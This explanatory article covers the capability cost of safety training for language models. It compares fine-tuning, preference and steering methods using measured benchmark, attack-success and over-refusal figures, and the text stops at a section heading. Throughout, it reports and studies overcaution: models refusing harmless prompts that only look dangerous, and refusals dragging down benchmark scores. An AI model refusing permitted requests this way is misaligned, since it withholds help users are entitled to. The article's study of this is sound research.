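# Why some safety training methods cost less capability than others

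## What is lost in safety training and how the loss is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. A shorter phase called post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, even when a user disguises them as fiction or role-play. This training often makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or, especially in work on reasoning models, the safety tax. An early case was InstructGPT, whose scores on some public language tests fell after OpenAI trained it on human feedback (Canale, *Toward Alignment Scaling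 Laws*, 2026).

The size of the loss varies with the training method. There are four main families:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs harmful requests with written refusals and trains the model to reproduce those refusals token by token.
- Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same request and makes the better one, here usually the refusal, more likely relative to the worse one. DPO, the best-known version, compares the model with a frozen reference model; ORPO uses no reference model.
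- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
- Representation methods work on the activations inside the network. Some retrain the weights until harmful requests produce different activations, while others, known as steering, alter the activations as the model runs.

Developers usually combine several of these methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the common sequence as supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

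### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Computing it requires a list of harmful requests and a judge, usually another language model, that decides whether each reply counts as harmful. Most tests also apply a jailbreak, which is a rewording or added text designed to get past the refusal. The requests, judges and jailbreaks vary from paper to paper, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are therefore between ASRs that measure different things.

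The number of attempts alone can produce a large difference in attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a jailbreak works on 1% of tries against any request. With one try per request, the ASR is 1%. With fifty tries per request, if one success is enough, the ASR is just under 40%.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, usually with prompts that only look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 such prompts, all written by hand ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and 200 unsafe ones to catch models that score well by answering everything. It counts full and partial refusals separately. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation,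 and 14% without it. Over-refusal this severe has mostly disappeared, but the comparison still shows that part of what looks like an effect of training can come from how the model is deployed, because the weights were the same in both runs.

*OR-Bench* (2024) replaces the hand-written prompts with ones made by a language model, which rewrites harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tests models that take images and adds a third outcome besides answering and refusing. In a "safe completion", the model does the harmless part of the task, such as describing a picture, and warns about the dangerous text in it.

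It would be natural to expect the two error rates to trade off, so that cautious models answer fewer harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found practically no correlation between the two (r = −0.03). Four of their models on the OR-Bench prompts show the spread:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given a harmful answer |
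|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata does badly on both ASR and over-refusal, and Qwen does well on both, so a low ASR does not always come with heavy over-refusal. The correlation is across models from different developers, trained with different data and recipes, so it doesn't show what happens to a single model as its developer applies one method more strongly. Al Hasan and Biswas also scored the replies with two judge models. The over-refusal rates barely changed between judges, but the harmful-compliance rates changed substantially, which is one more reason to distrust comparisons of ASRs across papers.

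### The tax as a difference of scores

Researchers measure general capability with a few standard tests. MMLU tests knowledge with a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPQA does so with harder, graduate-level science questions. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics. HumanEval tests coding by running the programs that the model writes. IFEval checks whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval test conversation by having another language model grade the replies. The leading models of 2026 score close to the maximum on several of these tests, but many experiments on safety training use open models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose scores can still drop measurably.

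Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as a simple difference:

tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_before and θ_safe are the model's weights before and after safety training, and Φ is the score on a fixed set of capability tests. The tax is positive when the model loses capability and negative when it improves, as it sometimes does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, therefore recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

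The measured loss depends heavily on the choice of tests, and an average can hide large differences between them. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 10,000 safety examples. Its score fell from 71.07 to 66.21 on MMLU, a loss of 4.86 points, and from 67.28 to 41.22 on IFEval, a loss of 26.06. Its GPQA score rose slightly, from 22.90 to 23.57, but GPQA offers four options per question, so the model was already at the level of guessing before the training and had no measurable ability to lose.

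The measured tax also depends on which model counts as "before". Sun and colleagues, like most experimenters, start from a released assistant, though the formula implies a model fresh from pretraining. The assistant's developer has already put it through safety training, so any capability lost then is already missing from the baseline and isn't counted in the measured tax.

### Comparing methods at equal safety

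Suppose that method A costs 2 points of capability and brings the ASR down to 20%, while method B costs 4 points and brings it down to 5%. (These numbers, and the ones in the next table, are invented.) Method A has the smaller tax, but that does not make it the cheaper method, because it has bought less safety. To find out which is cheaper, someone has to train A until it also reaches 5%, or stop B when it reaches 20%. The result might look like this:

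| | Loss at 20% ASR | Loss at 5% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2 points | 7 points |
| Method B | 3 points | 4 points |

A loses less capability if the developer can accept 20%, and B loses less if the developer needs 5%. The original two results were not enough to show this, because different numbers in the two empty cells could have made either method the better one at both targets.

Canale defines the capability cost of a method as what the model loses when it reaches a fixed safety target, expressed either as points on a fixed set of tests or as the training compute that the drop is worth. A fuller measure is the whole trade-off curve. To draw it, a researcher repeats the training with more or fewer steps, more or less safety data, or a stronger or weaker pull toward the original model, and plots capability against attack success rate for every run. If one method's curve lies above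 another's everywhere, that method loses less capability at any safety target. If the curves cross, there is no overall ranking. Each curve takes many training runs, and much of the literature reports a single point per method.

Published single points can mislead in the same way as the invented ones. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO lowered its IFEval score by 1.11 points and SFT lowered it by 7.03. But DPO also improved safety less than half as much. It raised the model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests where a higher score here means a safer model, from 44.83 to 63.60, while SFT raised it to 90.48.

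A safety method can preserve capability simply because it has almost no effect, so its capability loss should be judged alongside its safety gain. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared DPO with three kinds of steering, using the same number of safety examples from the same source, and averaged the results over three models. Under a role-play jailbreak, the untreated models had an attack success rate of 41.1%. Contrastive activation addition, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, left the rate at 40.7% and MMLU intact. DPO cut the rate to 2.7% and lowered MMLU by 0.6 points.

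Methods that differ in safety can be compared directly only when the safer one also loses less capability. A third method in the same experiment, flow-based steering, reached an ASR of only 30.8% and lost 4.3 points of MMLU, with about the same over-refusal as DPO. At those settings DPO was safer and lost less on MMLU, so no curve is needed to rank the two on that test. However, flow-based steering scored 79.3% on HumanEval and DPO scored 71.3%, so the ranking does not hold for capability in general.

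Researchers can also hold capability fixed and compare how much safety each method delivers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at the most robust point in training before capability scores measurably drop. This is just as fair, provided that the capability tests detect every loss that would matter to a user, which they may not.

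### Lost ability and unwillingness

A model can score lower after safety training because it knows less or because it declines to answer. Suppose a model would get 65% of the questions on a test right. If safety training leaves its knowledge unchanged but makes it refuse a tenth of the questions, spread evenly over the test, it scores 0.9 × 65% = 58.5%. By the formula, the tax is 6.5 points, even though the drop comes entirely from refusals.

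The score also depends on which questions the model refuses. It drops to 55% if all the refusals fall on questions the model would have got right, and stays at 65% if they all fall on questions it would have got wrong. Reporting accuracy on only the answered questions is not quite enough, because those questions may be easier or harder than the rest. The clearest report gives the refusal rate alongside accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the answered ones.

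The way the tester reads the answer determines whether refusals affect the score. In one procedure, the model writes a reply and a program looks for the letter of the chosen option, so a refusal counts as a mistake. In the other, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and takes the highest, so the model cannot refuse. The invented model above would show no tax under this second procedure. Lambert notes that the first procedure is standard for models after post-training and the second for models before it.

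Refusals have affected scores on real tests. *SafeLawBench* (2025), which introduces a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge related to safety, reports that several models refused questions outright. It suggests that one of them gained from worked examples in the prompt mainly because it refused less. The effect was much larger when the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few sensitive fields.

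The refusals in that case came from safeguards that Anthropic had added to the model, so the gap does not measure the effect of refusal training. The higher score also includes the older model's answers. The gap is now out of date, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The size of the drop still shows how much unwillingness to answer can lower a score in one field, even when the average hides the effect.

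The opposite error, missing a real loss, is as common. Most capability tests contain nothing that looks dangerous, so a model can become far more reluctant to answer without scoring lower on them. Merzouk and colleagues therefore measured over-refusal separately. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, the original model refused 53% of the harmless prompts. Their own method raised this to 66%. Latent adversarial training, an older method that trains the model to resist deliberate disturbances to its activations, raised it to 99%, even though the two methods had comparable attack success rates.

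### Answer formats and noise

Safety training can also change the format of a model's answers. A program that marks a mathematics test may look for the result inside a box or after the words "The answer is", and a model that stops using that format gets no credit for correct work. Lambert reports that formatting choices in the prompt can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. If a drop on one test disappears when the marking program accepts more formats, the model has not lost ability. Lambert also offers the rule of thumb that when a normally stable test such as MMLU falls by 10 to 20 points, something in the training setup is usually broken.

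Many reported capability losses are only a few percentage points, which could be due to chance because a test is a sample of questions. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, its score on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3 points. The model answers the same questions before and after safety training, so counting the questions on which the two versions differ gives a more precise comparison, but few papers report that count.

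Repeating a test on the same model also gives different results, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Lambert quotes typical standard deviations of 1.48 points for GPQA, 0.88 for IFEval and 0.22 for MMLU from the development of Olmo 3, an open model. A one-point loss on MMLU is therefore probably real, while a loss of the same size on GPQA could easily be chance.

Scores also vary when the training is repeated. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of training with standard DPO over three training runs each. On Llama-3-8B, the staged form scored 2.0 points lower on MMLU, where the spread between runs was 0.3 points. It scored 3.2 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, but this is weaker evidence of a difference because the spreads were 1.3 and 1.7 points.

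### KL divergence and LoRA

Explanations of the tax often start from how far training has moved the model, and the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes when P and Q swap places.

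In a hypothetical example, a model can only answer or refuse a borderline chemistry question. Before safety training, it answers with probability 0.99 and refuses with probability 0.01. After safety training, the two replies are equally likely.

- D(new‖original) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61
- D(original‖new) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

The first value is large because the new model often gives a reply that the original almost never gave. If the change had instead been from even odds to 0.99 and 0.01, the two values would swap, making the second larger, because the new model has nearly dropped a reply that the original gave half the time. A penalty on the first direction therefore mainly discourages new behaviour, while one on the second mainly discourages the loss of old behaviour. Reinforcement learning on language models normally uses the first,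 which Lambert calls the reverse KL. The second is the forward KL.

Neither value measures capability. Safety training is supposed to stop the model from responding to harmful requests as it did before, so a large divergence on those requests is the goal. A KL figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts the researcher used to compute it.

The other recurring tool is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources and works with any of the training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction BA, the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. The shared inner dimension of B and A is the rank. At rank 64, which Merzouk and colleagues used, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 trainable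 numbers, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. A low rank limits the kinds of change that training can make to a layer but not their size, so even a rank-1 correction can be large enough to wreck the model.

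## Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

The safe replies in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) exist in writing before the training starts. A person may have written them, or a larger model, or an earlier copy of the model in training. For each pair of request and reply, the training program does the following:

1. It feeds the request and the reply to the model, which computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in the reply.
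2. It looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the written reply and takes the negative logarithm, so an unexpected token adds a lot and an expected one almost nothing.
3. It adds these numbers up over the whole reply. The sum is the cross-entropy loss.
4. It works out how the loss would change with each weight in the model and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

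For a request x and a reply made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ ln p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where the sum runs over the positions t and y_<t is the part of the reply before position t. The formula contains a request and a reply and nothing else. The weights that produce refusals also do algebra, but no term in the formula rises when the model gets worse at algebra. If a step that makes the refusal likelier also damages algebra, training carries on regardless.

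The loss also depends on one exact wording, although thousands of other refusals would be just as safe. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 50% of the time, "I" (as in "I can't help") 30%, "Sorry" 19% and "Unfortunately" 1%, and the refusal in the training example starts with "Unfortunately". The update raises the score of "Unfortunately" and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. About half of the downward push therefore falls on "I" and "Sorry", which would also have led to good refusals.

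Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give a formula that separates the two kinds of change:

D(r‖p) = −ln α + D(r‖p⁺)

Here p is the original model's distribution over whole replies, r is the distribution the training replies come from, and α is the probability that the original model gives a safe reply. Removing the unsafe replies from p and scaling up the rest gives p⁺. The term −ln α is the least the model has to move to always be safe, and D(r‖p⁺) is the extra movement needed to be safe in the same way as the training data.

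Suppose the model refuses a request 10% of the time and produces the exact refusal in the training data with probability 10⁻⁷. If that refusal is the only training reply, the total divergence is −ln(10⁻⁷) ≈ 16.1, of which only −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3 is needed for safety. The other 13.8 comes from matching the exact wording. If the training replies are instead a large sample of the model's own refusals, r equals p⁺ and the extra term is zero. Lee and colleagues caution that a small divergence does not guarantee that other skills survive, so the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment.

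### The Safety Tax experiments

The most cited measurements come from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of large reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* describes a two-stage process in which a developer trains an ordinary assistant to reason, then trains it on safety data. Huang and colleagues skipped the first stage by downloading three existing reasoning models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, all built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. For the second stage, they ran SFT on all the weights, with five passes over 1,000 examples.

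They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, every reply has the same one-sentence chain of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. The other set is a sample of 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which a larger DeepSeek model reasons for several paragraphs about the request before it replies. To measure attack success rate (ASR), they sent each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and had a moderation model classify the answers. The results for s1.1-32B, in percent, were:

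| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe, and both datasets reduced the attack success rate. DirectRefusal lowered average reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, and SafeChain lowered it by 7.1. After DirectRefusal, the model scored lower on all three tests than the Qwen model had before reasoning training, so it lost more than reasoning training had added. AIME has only 30 questions, so its fall from 40.0% to 13.3% is a difference of eight answers, but the drop on the 500 questions of MATH500 is far too large to be chance.

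The comparison between the two datasets is less clear, because they improved safety by different amounts. After training on SafeChain, the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Each dataset has only one result per model, so the results don't show how much capability the model would have lost if SafeChain had reached an ASR of 1%, or if a shorter run of DirectRefusal had stopped at 30%.

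The other two models, which Huang and colleagues tested on GPQA only, offer limited evidence on whether models lose reasoning ability because they learn to refuse. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points after SafeChain (from 49.5% to 41.4%), but its ASR rose from 29.5% to 30.5%, so it got no safer, at least on this test. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to refuse caused the loss. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1.0 point after SafeChain, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because a closely related model wrote the SafeChain replies, so the text was already familiar. But its ASR also fell by less than nine points, so it may have lost little accuracy because the training had little effect. After DirectRefusal, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.2 points and LIMO-32B lost 14.6.

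Part of the drop in accuracy after DirectRefusal training could come from the model refusing questions or no longer reasoning before it answers, rather than from lost ability. A model trained 5,000 times on the same dismissive sentence in place of a chain of reasoning might well stop reasoning about mathematics too. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and harmful answers but not refusals of harmless questions. In their one printed example, the DirectRefusal model gave its stock refusal when asked for "the f word" in Spanish, which many users would count as over-refusal.

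### Rewriting the refusals in the model's own words

If unfamiliar text causes the damage, rewording the same refusals should reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same series. Before training, the model rewrites each reply in the dataset in its own words, handling the chain of reasoning and the answer separately. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or mentions the rewriting task, a filter restores the original text. Training then uses the ordinary SFT loss and the same settings.

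They did this for DirectRefusal and for two other datasets of about 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 contains long chains of reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1, that cite a safety policy. R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step scheme, and its harmful examples all end with the same sentence and an empty answer. In the next table, reasoning is the average accuracy on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Safety is the average share of safe replies to three sets of harmful requests, including jailbreaks.

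| | Reasoning | Safety | ASR on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original text | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original text | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original text | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

R1-ACT gives the cleanest comparison in this literature because its original and rewritten versions are equally safe on every measure, while the rewritten version scores 21.2 points higher on reasoning. Rewriting DirectRefusal raised reasoning by 30.2 points with a slight loss of safety, and rewriting STAR-1 raised it by only 3.4 points. Rewriting removed 77% of the tax for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1, but a substantial tax of 9 to 16 points remained in every case. The pattern was similar on s1.1-32B,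 where Xie and colleagues swapped MMLU-Pro for AIME. Training on the original DirectRefusal text lowered reasoning by 21.4 points, and training on the rewritten text lowered it by 8.3.

Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of data. As the number of original DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 300 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the trained model's answers to mathematics questions grew less similar to the starting model's. They then fixed the number at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, which increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both series include 600 examples with no rewriting, but this setting scored 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so results can apparently shift by a dozen points for no stated reason. Both trends are about three times that size, but a gap like the 3.4 points for STAR-1 could be noise.

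The absolute scores also need some caution, because the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, scored 57.4% on MMLU-Pro in these tests, while s1.1-7B scored 28.7%. A likely cause is the limit of 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together, which would cut off a model that thinks at length.

Most of the thousand examples were unnecessary for safety. Training on just ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and training on ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%. The model could evidently refuse already and needed little training to do it. In the runs that varied the number of examples, each batch beyond the first ten improved safety only slightly and reduced reasoning ability considerably.

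### Length, wording and authorship

DirectRefusal's training examples are short, repetitive and unlike the model's own output, and any of these traits could reduce capability. Shortness is the most obvious possible cause, since a reasoning model trained to answer without reasoning might lose the habit. Lee and colleagues tested this by having models write their own safety data, then deleting the chains of reasoning from the refusals and leaving everything else unchanged. Without the chains, average reasoning accuracy was 3.5 points lower on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B (64.1% against 67.6%) and 2 points lower on Qwen3-0.6B. Both drops are much smaller than the 30 points lost with DirectRefusal.

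Repetition in the training data seems to reduce capability more than short reasoning does. The rewritten DirectRefusal example that Xie and colleagues print still has only one sentence of reasoning ("For safety, I must not answer this question"), so the model recovered most of its reasoning accuracy without seeing longer chains. Rewriting let that sentence vary between examples. Results from the three original datasets fit this explanation. DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, which both repeat a stock sentence, lowered reasoning accuracy by 39.3 and 36.7 points, while STAR-1, whose text varies, lowered it by 17.1 points at about the same safety score.

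The loss in capability also depends on which model wrote the safety data, even when the models are similar in size. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each write a safety dataset from the same prompts, then trained each model on the other's dataset. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy fell 22.6 points to about 42%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 54%, so imitation of a weaker reasoner does not fully explain the drop.

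Unfamiliarity alone does not predict the loss. Lee and colleagues computed each dataset's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for the model's own data. Yet reasoning accuracy, which was 64.9% before training, was 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after training on the model's own data. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, so a small amount of unfamiliar text may do less harm than a large amount.

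The strength of the training matters as much as the text. Huang and colleagues changed all the weights, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only low-rank corrections to them, and found DirectRefusal far less destructive. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B lost 4.7 points, and Qwen3-8B gained 1.9. Safety was correspondingly weaker, with the models giving harmful answers to 32% and 24% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set. But over-refusal was no weaker, and the two models refused 50% and 38% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from less than 1%.

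### Mixing in ordinary data

Developers rarely train on refusals alone. They usually add ordinary requests with helpful replies, so the loss also penalizes refusing requests the model should answer. If the model starts to refuse cooking questions, for example, the loss on the cooking examples rises and the next update makes those refusals less likely. This only works for requests that resemble the ones in the training mix.

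Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why refusal spreads in the first place. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. A training step on request x changes the reply to another request x′ roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)ᵀ

where z is the set of scores that the model gives to possible first tokens and ∇z records how those scores depend on each weight. K is large when the two requests rely on the weights in the same way. Lu and colleagues found high values between harmful requests and harmless ones that only look harmful ("How to kill a python process"), and the values barely moved during SFT. So every lesson in refusing the one is also a lesson in refusing the other. Despite a ratio of twenty ordinary examples to one refusal, the trained models rejected more than 20% of the harmless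 prompts that look dangerous. Even for a question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% partway through training of the smallest model.

Lu and colleagues added a preliminary stage that pushes apart the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. With this stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, up from 34%, and safety was almost unchanged (95% before, 94% after). This supports their account that refusals spread to harmless requests because their activations are similar to those for harmful ones.

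Training a model on safe replies in its own words does not prevent this problem. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies it had written itself. They then repeated the training with the same prompts in the same order, interleaved with an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. A control run used only plain harmless prompts.

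| Training data | ASR on jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless jailbreak lookalikes | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Without the lookalikes, the model had learned to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak. Adding them removed much of the over-refusal but raised ASR by three points, and the mixed model still refused more than twice as many lookalikes as the original. R1-ACT's results also depend on the mix. After training on its full version, which contains 100 harmless examples, s1.1-7B answered 81% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 44% after training on ten harmful examples.

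The share of general data in the training mix matters more than the amount. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on training a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a round in which the developers added many more refusals but kept the amount of general data constant. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. In a controlled scan from 10% to 60% general data, safety held up to a share of 30% and weakened from 40%, while over-refusal fell until the share reached 50% and then rose again. *DataRx* (2026) reports the same general trade-off for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, except with one safety dataset. A few examples from that dataset cut the attack success rate sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it, perhaps because the selected examples covered too narrow a range of harms.

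This evidence concerns over-refusal, and the evidence that ordinary data also protects knowledge and reasoning is weaker. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared mixes of about 10,000 examples that were all safety, half safety or all general, and found little difference in scores on general tests. For Qwen3-8B trained on replies by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 77.6%, 78.3% and 77.6% respectively, while the ASR was 7.0%, 10.5% and 20.4%. Every reply in these mixes included a chain of reasoning about the goal of the request, the relevant facts and the consequences. The safety examples therefore also trained reasoning, which may be why the all-safety mix did about as well as the others on general tests.

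### The loss function's share of the cost

Cross-entropy loss can improve or damage a model's capability depending on the training text, because it pushes the model towards the replies in that text regardless of how much they disturb it. The developers of s1.1-32B used this loss to fine-tune on a small set of worked solutions, and average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 63.4% in measurements by Huang and colleagues. DirectRefusal then erased the entire gain with the same loss and different text.

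Training on a model's own replies is not always better. When Zhao and colleagues started from base models, which have had no post-training, training on replies by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to higher scores on general tests than training on the model's own replies at every size. On the balanced mix, the difference was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.7 for Qwen3-8B. A base model can still learn much from a stronger model's replies, whereas a finished reasoning model already has skills it could lose, and training on its own text appears to help mainly by disturbing those skills less.

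Isolating the loss function's effect on capability requires changing the loss while keeping the training text roughly constant. Lee and colleagues did this on a small scale with Qwen3-0.6B. They kept the usual loss for the model's own refusals, but for harmless requests they replaced it with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, computed over the whole vocabulary at each token. Reasoning accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.5%, slightly above the original model's 45.0%, and safety also improved slightly.

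A larger test comes from Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They took five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained all the weights in three ways, drawing the prompts, harmful and harmless, from SafeChain each time. Two of the ways were SFT, on a larger model's replies or on the model's own. In the third, the model writes fresh replies throughout training, and a frozen copy of it that has a safety instruction in its prompt supplies a full set of probabilities for each token, which the model learns to match. Averages over the five models, in percent, come out as follows:

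| | Reasoning and coding, five tests | GSM8K and MATH500 only | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 68.3 | 87.6 | 54.1 |
| SFT on a larger model's replies | 63.8 | 82.4 | 41.3 |
| SFT on the model's own replies | 64.8 | 83.3 | 17.2 |
| Matching the frozen copy on fresh replies | 67.9 | 84.5 | 12.5 |

All three methods made the models safer but reduced their capability. SFT on the model's own replies improved safety more and reduced capability less than SFT on a larger model's replies. The third method did better than either on both measures, so the three can be ranked without weighing safety against capability. On the five tests together, SFT on the larger model's replies lowered capability by 4.5 points, SFT on the model's own replies by 3.5, and the third method by 0.5. Changing the training method therefore reduced the loss by 3.0 points, about three times the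 1.0-point reduction from changing the source of the text.

The benefits were smaller in mathematics, where switching the text reduced the drop in score by 0.9 points, switching the method reduced it by 1.2, and a drop of 3.1 points remained. Much of the third method's advantage comes from coding, especially HumanEval, where its average score was higher than before any safety training. HumanEval has 164 problems and Fu and colleagues ran it once per model, so some of that may be luck. The method also changes more than the loss function. It uses fresh replies at every stage, and Fu and colleagues chose its safety instruction from 30 candidates for how well it turned unsafe replies into safe ones.

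They attribute the loss function's share to SFT weighting every token of a refusal equally, though few tokens determine whether the model refuses. On 500 harmful requests, the frozen copy and the original model differed most within the first ten tokens of the reply and much less after the thirtieth. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 80% of the training signal in this kind of method comes from about 8% of the tokens, and that training on about 2% of tokens preserved reasoning better than training on all of them. This explanation implies that most of an SFT update on a long refusal teaches style.

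That cannot be the main reason for the largest drops in capability, because DirectRefusal has the least surplus text of any dataset and reduced capability the most. The rewriting experiments, which kept the loss function unchanged, show that the text accounts for well over half of the drop when the training mix contains only a stock refusal. When the mix contains varied replies, chains of reasoning and harmless prompts, the total drop shrinks to a few points, and the choice of loss function and the use of fresh replies account for at least as much of it as the text does.

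## Preference optimization and the anchor to the original model

The SFT loss contains nothing about what the model should keep. Preference optimization starts from an objective that does. Let r(y) be the reward of a reply y, a number for how good the reply is, and let p_ref be the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. For a given prompt, the goal is the distribution p over replies that maximizes

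E_p[r(y)] − β · D(p‖p_ref)

The first term of the objective is the average reward of the model's replies. The second is the KL anchor, a penalty equal to a constant β times the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. A change that makes the model refuse harmful requests can increase the reward by more than it increases the penalty, while a change that earns no reward only adds to the penalty. In theory, this should protect the model's other abilities better than SFT does. In practice, the amount of protection depends on how a method turns the objective into a loss.

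### From the objective to the DPO loss

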